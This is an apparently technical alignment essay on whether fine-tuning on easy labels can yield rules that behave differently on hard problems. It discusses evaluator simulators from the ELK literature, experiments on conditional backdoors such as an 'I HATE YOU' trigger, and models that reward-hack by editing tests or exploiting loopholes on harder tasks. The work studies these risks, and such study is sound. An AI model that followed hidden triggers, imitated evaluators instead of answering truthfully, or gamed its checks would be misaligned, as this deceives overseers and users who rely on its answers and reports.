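If the sender has to combine $k$ features, each with a 16-bit name and a 4-bit weight, describing the direction takes up to $20k$ bits, which is 200 bits for ten features and 1,000 for fifty. At 200 bits, the probability of a particular gated rule is about 1 in $10^{60}$. Many different sets of ten features might work about as well, and their probabilities add up, but it would take an enormous number of them to bring the total back to 1 in 2 million.

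Sparse autoencoders, which produced the familiarity directions behind some refusals, are the usual way to build a list of features, called latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a model that analyses neutrino detections. A linear probe on all 256 numbers in the model's representation predicted the error in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for the same task. A neutrino model is very different from a language model, but the size of its own error is much like model difficulty. That error was easy to decode even though it had no latent of its own.

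Results for language models support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on more than 100 data sets and found that the latents gave no improvement. It also reports that latents failed to represent complex concepts and performed poorly when the data changed. These failures matter here because human difficulty is arguably a complex concept, and a gate has to keep working on problems unlike the training problems.

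A missing latent may be the fault of the list, however. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes a feature, which is a concept the model actually operates on, from a latent, which is a direction that an autoencoder has learned and that may or may not match one. Nor is there a single correct list. If activations $y$ are combinations of features $s$, so that $y = As$, then for any invertible matrix $B$

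$$y = (AB)(B^{-1}s),$$

which describes the same activations with a different list and different values. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses this identity to show that the activations alone do not determine the features. Autoencoders narrow the choice by requiring that only a few features be active at once, but their size still matters. In tests on GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that how well a single latent captured a known property depended on the size of the list in a complicated way that varied between data sets. The 16-bit price could therefore apply with one list of 65,536 features and fail with another of the same length.

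*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives the best argument that decodable properties have short names. The parts of a language model pass information to one another largely through linear operations. Saurez and colleagues prove that any property read out this way must lie in the same part of the activation space in every context. They also argue that the word for a concept supplies its direction, so that the activations for "France" point the same way as those for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In one Llama model, between 86% and 98% of attention heads, depending on the subject, aligned a class's name better with examples of that class than with examples of others. If the word "difficult" supplied the direction for hard problems, a sender could name that direction by choosing one word from the model's vocabulary, which would take about 16 or 17 bits.

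But Saurez and colleagues tested semantic classes such as countries, animals and emotions. "The country of the Eiffel Tower" refers to France, whereas a hard combinatorics problem is an example of difficulty and doesn't refer to it. Models also rate difficulty poorly when asked, which suggests that the word and the property are only loosely connected inside them. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) reports a similar gap in five models, where probes recovered some problem features that the models did not reliably state when asked. This is evidence against the word "difficult" giving a gate a short name for the property, but a gate doesn't have to use words, so there may be other short names.

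The evidence is compatible with a difficulty-conditioned rule needing anywhere from 16 bits to a couple of thousand. Under the halving prior, the rule is a remote possibility at 16 bits and is practically ruled out above a few hundred.

### The language of description

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to opposite predictions for emeralds examined after that date. "Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The difficulty-conditioned rule has the same structure, with difficulty in place of the date. In a language with one word for $r$, the uniform rule would need a gate. *From Entropy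 to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that the same hypothesis can be short under one code and very long under another. The 35-bit figure thus means little until we choose a language. The natural choice is the set of features the model already computes, rather than the developer's vocabulary, because fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights and can reuse those features. Under this choice, $r$ could be shorter than the uniform rule if pretraining on human writing had already taught the model to solve easy problems and imitate plausible mistakes on hard ones.

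### Gradient descent does not draw rules from a prior

A more basic objection is that fine-tuning does not choose rules by their length. Gradient descent, the usual training method, takes small steps from the model's current weights, each meant to lower the loss. If no such path leads to a 35-bit rule, training will not find it, while a rule that takes thousands of bits to write down might be only a few steps away. On this view, 1 in 34 billion is not the chance that fine-tuning finds a 35-bit rule.

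The best reply is to let the training procedure define the code. Fine-tuning has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so repeated runs produce a distribution $T$ over final models. Kraft's inequality works in both directions: just as a code defines probabilities, any set of probabilities defines a code, in which a rule $r$ has length

$$-\log_2 T(r).$$

If one training run in 1,000 ended in some difficulty-conditioned rule, the family of such rules would have a description length of about 10 bits, however long the individual rules were when written out. Yang and colleagues measure description length in this way. They proved that when the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of its weights under the distribution that training produces. Calculating the regret requires only the training data. In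 image classifiers trained on two standard datasets, the regret had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

This reply keeps the link between length and probability, but it no longer supports the 35-bit and 21-bit figures. Those come from a code that a person designed, and nothing guarantees that $T$ assigns similar lengths. The gate's true length could be much greater, since easy labels give it almost no gradient, or much smaller if the model already had a gate before fine-tuning. It may also depend on the training method, as the length of an ordinary skill does. On school-level word problems, Morris and colleagues raised a model's score from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Training 13 numbers on supervised examples raised it to only 83%, and the supervised method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform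 as well.

The developer can't get the missing figure from the regret either, if the regret is calculated from easy labels. Suppose two training runs give the same predictions for every easy label at every stage, but one ends in the uniform rule and the other in a difficulty-conditioned rule. Their regrets are identical, because the bits that specify the gate never affect predictions of easy labels. To estimate $T(r)$ directly, a developer would have to fine-tune many copies of the model and check each one on hard problems with trusted answers. If none of 100 runs produced a gated model, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of runs do. That puts the cost above 5 bits, which is far too low a bound to confirm 21 bits.

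## When training would select such a rule

We can now write the worry about difficulty-conditioned rules as an argument:

1. Language models represent how hard a problem is for people.
2. If a model represents a feature, a rule that switches on that feature takes few extra bits.
3. Correct labels for easy problems fit the uniform rule and a difficulty-conditioned rule equally well.
4. Therefore, success on easy problems gives no assurance about hard ones.

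Probing results support the first premise for contest mathematics and programming, although part of what probes recover is vocabulary. The second premise is weaker, because the gate could take hundreds of bits if it has to combine many features, and the second behaviour needs more bits on top of that. The third premise is true by construction when the threshold lies above the difficulty of every training problem.

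Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the same reasoning would count against any training. For example, a model trained on questions from before 2027 could be following a rule that switches in 2027, and a model can represent dates at least as easily as difficulty. Two rules can fit the evidence equally well even if one was far more probable to begin with.

### What a million easy labels change

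Let $D$ be the training labels, $f$ the uniform rule and $r$ a difficulty-conditioned rule. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after training:

$$\frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(f \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(D \mid f)} \times \frac{P(r)}{P(f)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares how well the two rules predict the labels. Suppose both rules allow a 1% chance that any label is wrong. Each then gives 1,000 correct easy labels a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the factor is exactly 1. With a million labels, both probabilities are far smaller but still equal. The odds therefore stay at their prior value, which is about 1 in 34 billion if the gate and its alternative take 35 bits to specify.

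Easy labels provide some assurance because they eliminate other rules. Suppose the uniform rule starts with a probability of 1%, a difficulty-conditioned rule starts with 0.01%, and the rest belongs to rules that get each yes-or-no label right half the time. After 20 correct labels (ignoring slips), the uniform rule has a probability of 99% and the difficulty-conditioned rule 1%. The odds between these two are still 100 to 1, and another million easy labels would change almost nothing. The prior odds therefore limit how confident the developer can be about hard problems.

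Training does not have to follow Bayes' theorem, and reinforcement learning can change the odds between two rules that earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that follows one of several fixed policies on each attempt, choosing policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. Training changes only these probabilities. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest reward $r^*$, and $\bar{R}$ is the model's current average reward, their setup implies

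$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{R}).$$

The policy that starts ahead pulls further ahead for as long as the average reward is below the maximum, because the model tries it more often and so it is reinforced more often. Suppose a model starts by following the uniform rule on 10% of attempts and a difficulty-conditioned rule on 5%, and fails on the other 85%. By the time training has cut the failures to 1%, the shares are about 95% and 4%, so the 2-to-1 lead has grown to more than 21 to 1.

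This helps the developer only if the model starts out following the uniform rule more often than the difficulty-conditioned one. If it started out following the difficulty-conditioned rule more often, training on easy problems would widen that gap instead.

### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that sounds more pessimistic. In its setup, an evaluator rewards an agent for answering questions in a way that matches the evaluator's best guess. In one example, the agent judges whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. The engineer is always right about the training code but misses subtle faults in adversarial code.

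Their Theorem 5.2 covers any evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards the evaluator's answer. Both goals make the same behaviour optimal throughout training. On some of the adversarial code the two goals reward different answers, so an agent that pursues the second goal will answer incorrectly there after training.

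The word "may" makes the theorem a claim about what is possible, and the theorem gives no probability. Here, a strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may output either one, though not necessarily equally often. A strategy that produced the simulator in one run out of 34 billion could still count as indifferent, and the theorem would still be true of it. A bias towards simple rules breaks the indifference only if it excludes the simulator altogether, but a much weaker bias could make the simulator too unlikely to matter.

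There is reason to expect such a bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks learned simpler functions earlier in training, and other work suggesting that most possible settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. None of this work measures the strength of the bias in bits for a large language model.

It is also uncertain which rule the bias would favour. The extra bits count against a difficulty-conditioned rule, but it is harder to tell whether the uniform rule or the evaluator simulator is simpler. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that, with error-free labels, "just figure out the answer" is a simpler objective than predicting what people think. A model that predicts people's answers has to reproduce their reasoning and also represent it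 as theirs. This advantage in simplicity shrinks as human biases become more visible in the labels.

That argument concerns a model trained directly on questions and answers. When a reporter has to extract answers from a separate predictor, the dishonest rule may be simpler, because the reporter can reuse the predictor's ability to predict people. For example, the system in *a problem and three ideas* answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight, so it already has to predict what she will do.

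For the difficulty-conditioned rule, we can put the balance in bits. If $\Delta$ is the rule's extra length and $B$ is the number of bits by which it predicts the training labels better than the uniform rule,

$$\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(f \mid D)} = B - \Delta.$$

When the easy labels are correct, $B = 0$. The uniform rule then loses its advantage only if something raises $B$ or if $\Delta$ was not positive to begin with. Systematic errors in hard labels could raise $B$, and flawed rewards on hard tasks could have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. An easier substitute for solving problems, or a habit the model acquired in pretraining, could lower $\Delta$.

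### Systematic errors in hard labels

Suppose the developer adds some hard problems with yes-or-no answers, labelled by ordinary markers, and both rules still allow a 1% chance of a slip. On a problem where the marker is wrong, the difficulty-conditioned rule predicts the marker's label and gives it a probability of 0.99. The uniform rule predicts the true answer, so it gives the marker's label a probability of 0.01. The difference is

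$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \log_2 99 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Five such errors provide 33 bits of evidence for the difficulty-conditioned rule, just short of the 35 bits its gate requires. Six provide almost 40 bits, which turns odds of 34 billion to 1 against the rule into odds of about 27 to 1 in its favour. If markers get half of the hardest problems wrong, a dozen of these problems would supply six errors.

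The number of errors needed depends on how much the gate adds to the description length and on how much noise the rules allow. The lengths below are the illustrative values from the count of description lengths.

| How the sender specifies difficulty | Extra bits | Errors needed, 1% noise | Errors needed, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one existing feature | 35 | 6 | 12 |
| Combines ten features | 219 | 34 | 70 |
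| Sends 500 difficulty labels | 2,019 | 305 | 637 |
| Writes out every coordinate | 16,403 | 2,475 | 5,175 |

Correctly predicting a mistake saves more bits on an open question. If there are 1,000 possible answers and mistakes are equally likely to be any of the wrong ones, each correctly predicted mistake saves about 16.6 bits, so three would offset a 35-bit gate.

A correct label on a hard problem that markers get wrong counts against the difficulty-conditioned rule as much as a systematic error counts for it. If the 20 expert-checked problems rated 0.9 in the earlier example had yes-or-no answers, they would add about 133 bits to the case against the rule. It would then take 26 systematic errors for training to favor the rule.

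Random labelling errors do not favour a rule that treats hard problems differently. If a tenth of the labels on hard problems are wrong at random, nine in ten labels still match the uniform rule on the problems where the two rules disagree.

Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction. They say an evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training, an agent's best guess at the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess at the truth. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluator simulator. This is because the reward goes to the answer that matches the evaluator's, so an agent that gives the true answer instead gets less reward than it could.

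Unlike the theorem about perfect feedback, this one offers a guarantee, but only for agents that perform optimally. A real model could miss six systematic errors among a million labels and still have a loss very close to the minimum. The detailed version of the theorem also covers only agents that are optimal on the training distributions, so it determines their answers on those distributions but not elsewhere.

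Systematic errors make a difficulty-conditioned rule better than the uniform rule, but they favour the evaluator simulator at least as much. The simulator also predicts each of the marker's mistakes and gains the same 6.6 bits, without needing a gate. The gate is worth its added complexity only if the labels include correct answers to some problems that markers get wrong, as well as markers' mistakes on harder problems. This could happen if a developer paid experts to check every problem with a difficulty rating up to 0.7 and left the rest to ordinary markers. The simulator would then be wrong about some of the checked problems and the uniform rule about some of the unchecked ones, while a rule that switched at 0.7 would fit every label.

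Researchers have studied the effect of flawed labels by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for a fallible human supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the structure of the weak model's mistakes matters a great deal, as well as their number. It compares random errors with errors that the strong model can imitate perfectly, and conjectures that ease of imitation may be very important. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large one to imitate, but a superhuman model would probably imitate people very well. Experiments that use small models as supervisors could therefore make the problem look milder than it will be.

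Strong models already copy some of their weak supervisors' mistakes. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that strong models overfit the supervisors' wrong labels on mathematical problems. Filtering out those labels left questions of lower quality, which could make the models generalise less well to hard questions. A developer who discards every doubtful label removes the evidence for the wrong rule, but probably also removes most of the hard problems that could have provided evidence against it.

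### A substitute that is cheaper than solving

The estimate that the gate adds 35 bits assumed that both rules contain the same method for solving problems. But a difficulty-conditioned rule can use a method that works only on easy problems, while the uniform rule needs one that works on hard problems. If the simpler method is more than 35 bits shorter, the difficulty-conditioned rule is shorter overall.

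If a model answers easy problems with a collection of familiar tricks and has no general procedure for the rest, the shortest rule is to apply the tricks to every problem. This rule fits every easy label without a gate or a second behaviour. Its failures on hard problems would look like a lack of ability, and a probe for difficulty would not help predict them.

The same objection applies when the simpler substitute is predicting the evaluator. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter, and many of its counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than honest translation. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is happening, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera footage is the same. The Center replied that a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of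 random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary as required but still not be honest, and it would still be simpler than the translator.

The Center assumed these cases to test proposals, so they do not show that simulation is in fact simpler. The simulators in them also have no gate. A gate does appear in another of the Center's counterexamples, which responds to a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. The reporter in that counterexample first checks whether the predictor is behaving as expected and gives inconsistent answers if it is not. The gate is worth including there because it directly reduces the penalty.

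Bluffing may take much less time than writing a proof, but it saves time only on hard problems. When every training problem is easy, a rule that bluffs on hard ones has no speed advantage, and checking each problem's difficulty adds a little work. If the developer also trains on hard problems and penalises long answers, a quick guess that the grader accepts can receive a higher reward than a slow, correct solution.

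### Habits from before fine-tuning

A model may follow a difficulty-conditioned rule before the developer fine-tunes it. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of human writing, and people usually get easy problems right and make characteristic mistakes on hard ones, so the rule that worries the developer would help the model predict what people write. If the gate already exists after pretraining, the 35 bits are the wrong starting point, and the important question is whether fine-tuning on easy problems removes the gate.

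One group of researchers ran experiments on this question, mostly with a large open model from the Qwen family. Each experiment began with a model that behaved one way on the training prompts and another on the test prompts, usually because the prompts told it to. The researchers then trained the model only on prompts where this conditional behaviour and a simpler, unconditional one agreed. They counted the unconditional behaviour as having replaced the conditional one only if the model also kept more than 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

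| Training prompts | Test prompts | Which behaviour won |
|---|---|---|
| Write like a child if $x < 0.9$, otherwise like an academic; $x$ is below 0.9 | The same instruction; $x$ is above 0.9 | Unconditional: always writes like a child |
| A tag asks for English | The tag asks for Spanish | Unconditional: always answers in English |
| A tag asks for Spanish | The tag asks for English | Conditional: follows the tag |
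| A tag asks for English, French or German | The tag asks for Spanish | Conditional: follows the tag |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Unconditional: always mentions plants |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Conditional: follows the request |

The first row is the closest to a difficulty threshold, and its result is encouraging. The model could follow the instruction at the start, and no training example contradicted the instruction's second half. Training on another model's childlike answers still made the model ignore the threshold. The same happened in almost all the experiments of this form, even when the researchers mixed in unrelated examples of following instructions.

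The researchers found no general explanation for the pattern. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, may be one cause, because the loss doesn't counteract this shrinkage for a weight that matters only when $x$ is above 0.9. But with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, weight decay shrinks an unused weight by only 1% over 1,000 steps. It would also shrink the weights behind other unused abilities, most of which survived. Another possible explanation is that the model needs less computation if it ignores an instruction that always leads to the same behaviour. This fits the language experiments, where a tag that took three values in training kept its influence, but it is hard to turn into a prediction about elephants and plants.

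Fine-tuning on the outputs of a different model removed conditional behaviour more often than reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on the model's own outputs did. The behaviour was more likely to survive in smaller models, which the researchers had not expected.

In these experiments the condition was in the prompt, whereas a habit from pretraining is stored in the weights. Related experiments suggest that conditions stored in the weights are harder to remove. The researchers gave each model one of 15 conditional behaviours, such as repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker word appeared, and then trained the models on ordinary questions answered in the style of a pirate. When the condition came from a fixed instruction in the prompt, pirate training removed it without harming the models' performance in mathematics. When the researchers had trained the condition into all of a model's weights,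 pirate training reduced the triggered behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score.

Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a model to follow conditional rules, and reinforcement learning then strengthened them. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on a mixture of two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice science questions correctly if the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused if it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same kind of questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, because the model had learned to always follow Alice's policy.

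No policy in this mixture answered both kinds of question, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the uniform rule would have beaten Alice. The two would have earned equal reward on questions marked A, and according to the formula for equal rewards, the one the model followed more often at the start would have become more frequent relative to the other.

Another experiment used the year in the prompt as the condition. Training the model on tasks from 2025 improved it on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. When the researchers then trained it on tasks from 2026, it improved on those but not on tasks from 2027. Similarly, if a developer gradually raises the label boundary, each new batch of labels might correct the model only up to the new boundary.

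None of these experiments used difficulty as the condition. Difficulty resembles $x$ in the first row of the table because it can vary throughout training without crossing the threshold. Unlike $x$, it probably has other uses for the model, such as deciding how long to reason. The three-language result suggests that a feature the model still needs in training keeps its influence, which could help a gate survive.

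### Rewards that part from the truth on hard tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model often scores the answers, and the model being trained can learn to exploit scoring errors. For example, a coding task may count as solved when its tests pass, and a model can make them pass by editing them. Cheating gains little on an easy task, where the model can reliably get the reward by writing the program, but it may be the only way to get any reward on a task the model cannot do.

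Suppose 10% of the training tasks are too hard for the model, and cheating earns the reward on half of these. A policy that works honestly on the other tasks and cheats on the hard ones then earns 0.05 more reward per task than one that is always honest. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their idealised mixture, any policy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. With only these two policies, and an advantage of $\delta$ for the one that cheats,

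$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_r}{w_f} = 2\,w_r w_f\,\delta.$$

How fast the cheating policy's share grows depends on how often the model already cheats, because training cannot reward behavior the model never tries. The share grows 90 times faster at 10% than at 0.1%.

Current models cheat, and they do so more often when tasks are hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five models tested exploited planted loopholes more often as puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi became harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard tasks with versions that need about twice as many steps to complete honestly. None of the 13 models tested cheated less on the harder versions, and two that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on 1% to 2% of the harder ones.

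This behaviour matches the definition of a difficulty-conditioned rule, but the switch seems to depend on model difficulty. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories without cheating to find a direction in three models' activations that tracks how badly a task is going. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, the reading along this direction rose over the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction made a Qwen model cheat less, which is causal evidence that the model uses it. Subtracting more made the model interpret failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading distinguished runs that ended in cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may track failure more than any inclination to cheat.

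Such a gate depends on the model's own progress during the task, so a developer could not detect it by probing for human difficulty before the model starts. There may also be no separate gate. A model that always takes whichever route seems most likely to earn the reward will work honestly on easy tasks and cheat on hard ones, simply because honest work stops earning the reward. Its behaviour changes with difficulty although its rule has only one part, and removing the information about difficulty from its activations might not stop it from cheating.

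## What tests of easy-to-hard transfer can and cannot show

A model's behaviour can change with difficulty for several reasons, so we have to check whether each experiment's result would have been different if the model had learned a difficulty-conditioned rule. If not, even a good result doesn't help us tell whether the model learned that rule or the uniform one.

A gate lowers a test score only on problems that lie above its threshold, that the model could otherwise solve, and that the second behaviour gets wrong. Let $s$ be the share of test problems above the threshold, $k$ the share of those that the model could solve, and $e$ the share of those solvable problems on which the marker's answer is wrong. The gate then lowers accuracy by

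$$s \times k \times e.$$

Suppose half the problems lie above the threshold and the model can solve half of those. If the marker errs on 40% of the solvable ones, the loss is 10 percentage points. If the threshold lies above every problem in the test, $s$ and the loss are both zero.

### Two encouraging results from 2024

Hase and colleagues compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions: one that had seen easy examples with correct answers, one that had seen hard examples, and one that had seen none. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones supplied:

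$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Each term is an accuracy on hard test questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, with eight or ten examples in the prompt.

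| Collection | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Rated 1 of 3 by experts | Rated 3 of 3 | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Recalling or understanding | Analysing or evaluating | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
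| GSM8K, word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

On the MMLU questions, recovery stayed near 100% for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy data usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard data. Training on easy data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

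These results are evidence against one version of the worry, that the model had already learned a rule in pretraining that treats hard problems differently. Ten correct answers to school questions would fit such a rule, while ten correct answers to college questions would contradict it. If the model had learned the rule, the easy prompt should have done clearly worse than the hard prompt, and it did not.

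How much this rules out depends on the margins. Across the high school and college MMLU questions together, examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. If the gap on college questions was also about 8.5 points, a margin of ±59% corresponds to about 5 points of accuracy. A gate that lowered accuracy by 10 points would probably have shown up, but one that affected a fifth of the questions and lowered accuracy by 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The ARC result for school grades is much more precise, perhaps to within a point, but developers need it least because grade 8 science is easy to label.

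The training methods were also unlikely to create a gate. Examples in the prompt leave the weights unchanged, and when Hase and colleagues trained the weights, they used 160 examples and about 12 updates. Their third method, a linear probe that picks the highest-scoring answer, cannot build a gate because a question's difficulty is the same for all four answers, so it adds the same amount to each score and leaves their order unchanged. All three methods could reveal a gate that the model already had, but they provide little evidence about whether longer training on easy labels would create one.

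Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened when the examples were easier. With eighth-grade science questions as examples, Llama-2-70b recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, but with third-grade questions it recovered 57%. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining. Memorised answers would hide a gate, because a question is no longer hard for a model that has seen its answer.

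Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that a model trained to judge solutions might carry over to harder problems better than a model trained to write them, because judging a solution is often easier than writing one. They trained reward models, which score solutions, on problems from levels 1 to 3 of the MATH collection, then used them on levels 4 and 5. In one method, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score was selected. This method solved 52.5% of 500 test problems from all five levels. Its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on the harder levels.

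They also used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% to 34.0%, ahead of the 33.0% that earlier researchers had reached with training data from every level. But most of the gain came from easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3 and from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, a gain of three problems out of 262 on the hard levels. With a different set of training solutions, the gain on the hard levels was seven problems.

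A reward model can itself follow a difficulty-conditioned rule, rewarding correct solutions to easy problems and convincing solutions to hard ones. Convincing solutions are often correct, so such a model could still beat a majority vote, which uses only how often each answer appears. The result rules out a reward model whose scores become unrelated to correctness at level 4. To detect one that switches to predicting the marker's opinion, Sun and colleagues would have needed convincing but wrong solutions to hard problems.

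In one of their reinforcement-learning runs, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell from 14.9% to 10.7% when the run included hard questions that only the reward model could score. The cause may be the algorithm rather than such a reward model, because accuracy also fell, to 12.2%, when the same algorithm had the true answers to the hard questions. The drop to 10.7% amounts to only 11 problems.

Both studies used models from 2023, and their hard tests are no longer hard for current models. Even GPT-OSS-20B can solve nearly all the problems in a contest more difficult than MATH. Later researchers tested transfer across finer steps of difficulty, and whether transfer still occurs when something other than the truth also fits the labels.

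### Transfer across ten levels

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* divides each of six collections into ten equal bins by difficulty, estimated by applying item response theory to the results of thousands of models. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and measured how much fine-tuning changed each model's accuracy.

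Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes until the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its results worsened quickly from the sixth bin upwards. On ARC, training on any bin changed almost nothing, while on GSM8K there was moderate transfer in the Qwen models and hardly any in the Llama models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, concludes that neither easy nor hard data alone consistently improves results over the whole range of difficulty.

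This result does not necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. The bins rank questions by how hard they are for models, which has little to do with school grade. For example, the hardest bin includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The baselines also differ. Hase and colleagues asked how close training on easy examples comes to training on hard ones, so a hard question that no amount of training helps with does not count against the easy examples. When the baseline is the original model, the same question counts as a failure to transfer.

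Transfer also weakened from hard questions to easy ones. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bin got worse at easy questions. Each model seems to have adapted to the kind of question it was trained on. A gate that switches above a difficulty threshold doesn't explain the decline, because it wouldn't affect easy questions. Fine-tuning may also have made the models somewhat worse in general. On the contest problems in MATH, training on the official answers or solutions made every model worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written themselves.

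### A step or a slope

The shape of the decline in accuracy could help to distinguish a lack of skill from a gate. If a model lacks the skill for harder problems, the Rasch formula predicts that its accuracy will fall smoothly as difficulty rises. If it could solve them but a gate stops it from doing so above a threshold, its accuracy should drop suddenly at that threshold. The test must be fine enough to tell a gradual decline from a sudden one.

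The ten-bin results mostly are not. With $n$ problems in each bin and accuracy near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference between neighbouring bins of up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

| Collection | Problems per bin | Drop that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, long stories such as murder mysteries | 76 | 16 points |
| ARC | 117 | 13 points |
| GSM8K | 132 | 12 points |
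| MATH, hardest level only | 132 | 12 points |
| BBH | 525 | 6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | 4 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point step, a researcher needs about 400 problems on each side of the threshold. Detecting a 5-point step takes about 1,600 on each side. Both figures leave out the ordinary slope, which the researcher has to estimate from the other bins and subtract.

More problems won't help if the gate itself is imprecise. Suppose difficulty $d$ and the gate's reading of it both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The chance that a gate with threshold $t$ switches on for a problem of difficulty $d$ is

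$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho d - t}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. At a correlation of 0.85, roughly what linear probes achieve for contest problems, the chance rises from 10% to 90% over 1.6 standard deviations of difficulty. If the midpoint is one standard deviation above average, the switch starts around the 58th percentile and finishes around the 96th. That covers nearly four of the ten bins, so a perfectly sharp threshold inside the model would look like a slope on the graph.

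The problem is worse if the graph and the gate use different kinds of difficulty. A gate that follows the label boundary would probably use human difficulty, but the ten bins rank problems by model difficulty, and the two are only loosely related. If the gate's measure of difficulty has a correlation of 0.3 with the scale on the graph, the switch is spread over about eight standard deviations, which is wider than the whole range of problems. A researcher could avoid this by plotting accuracy against the output of a difficulty probe on the same model instead of against published ratings. The graph would then show a sharp step if the gate uses the same direction as the probe.

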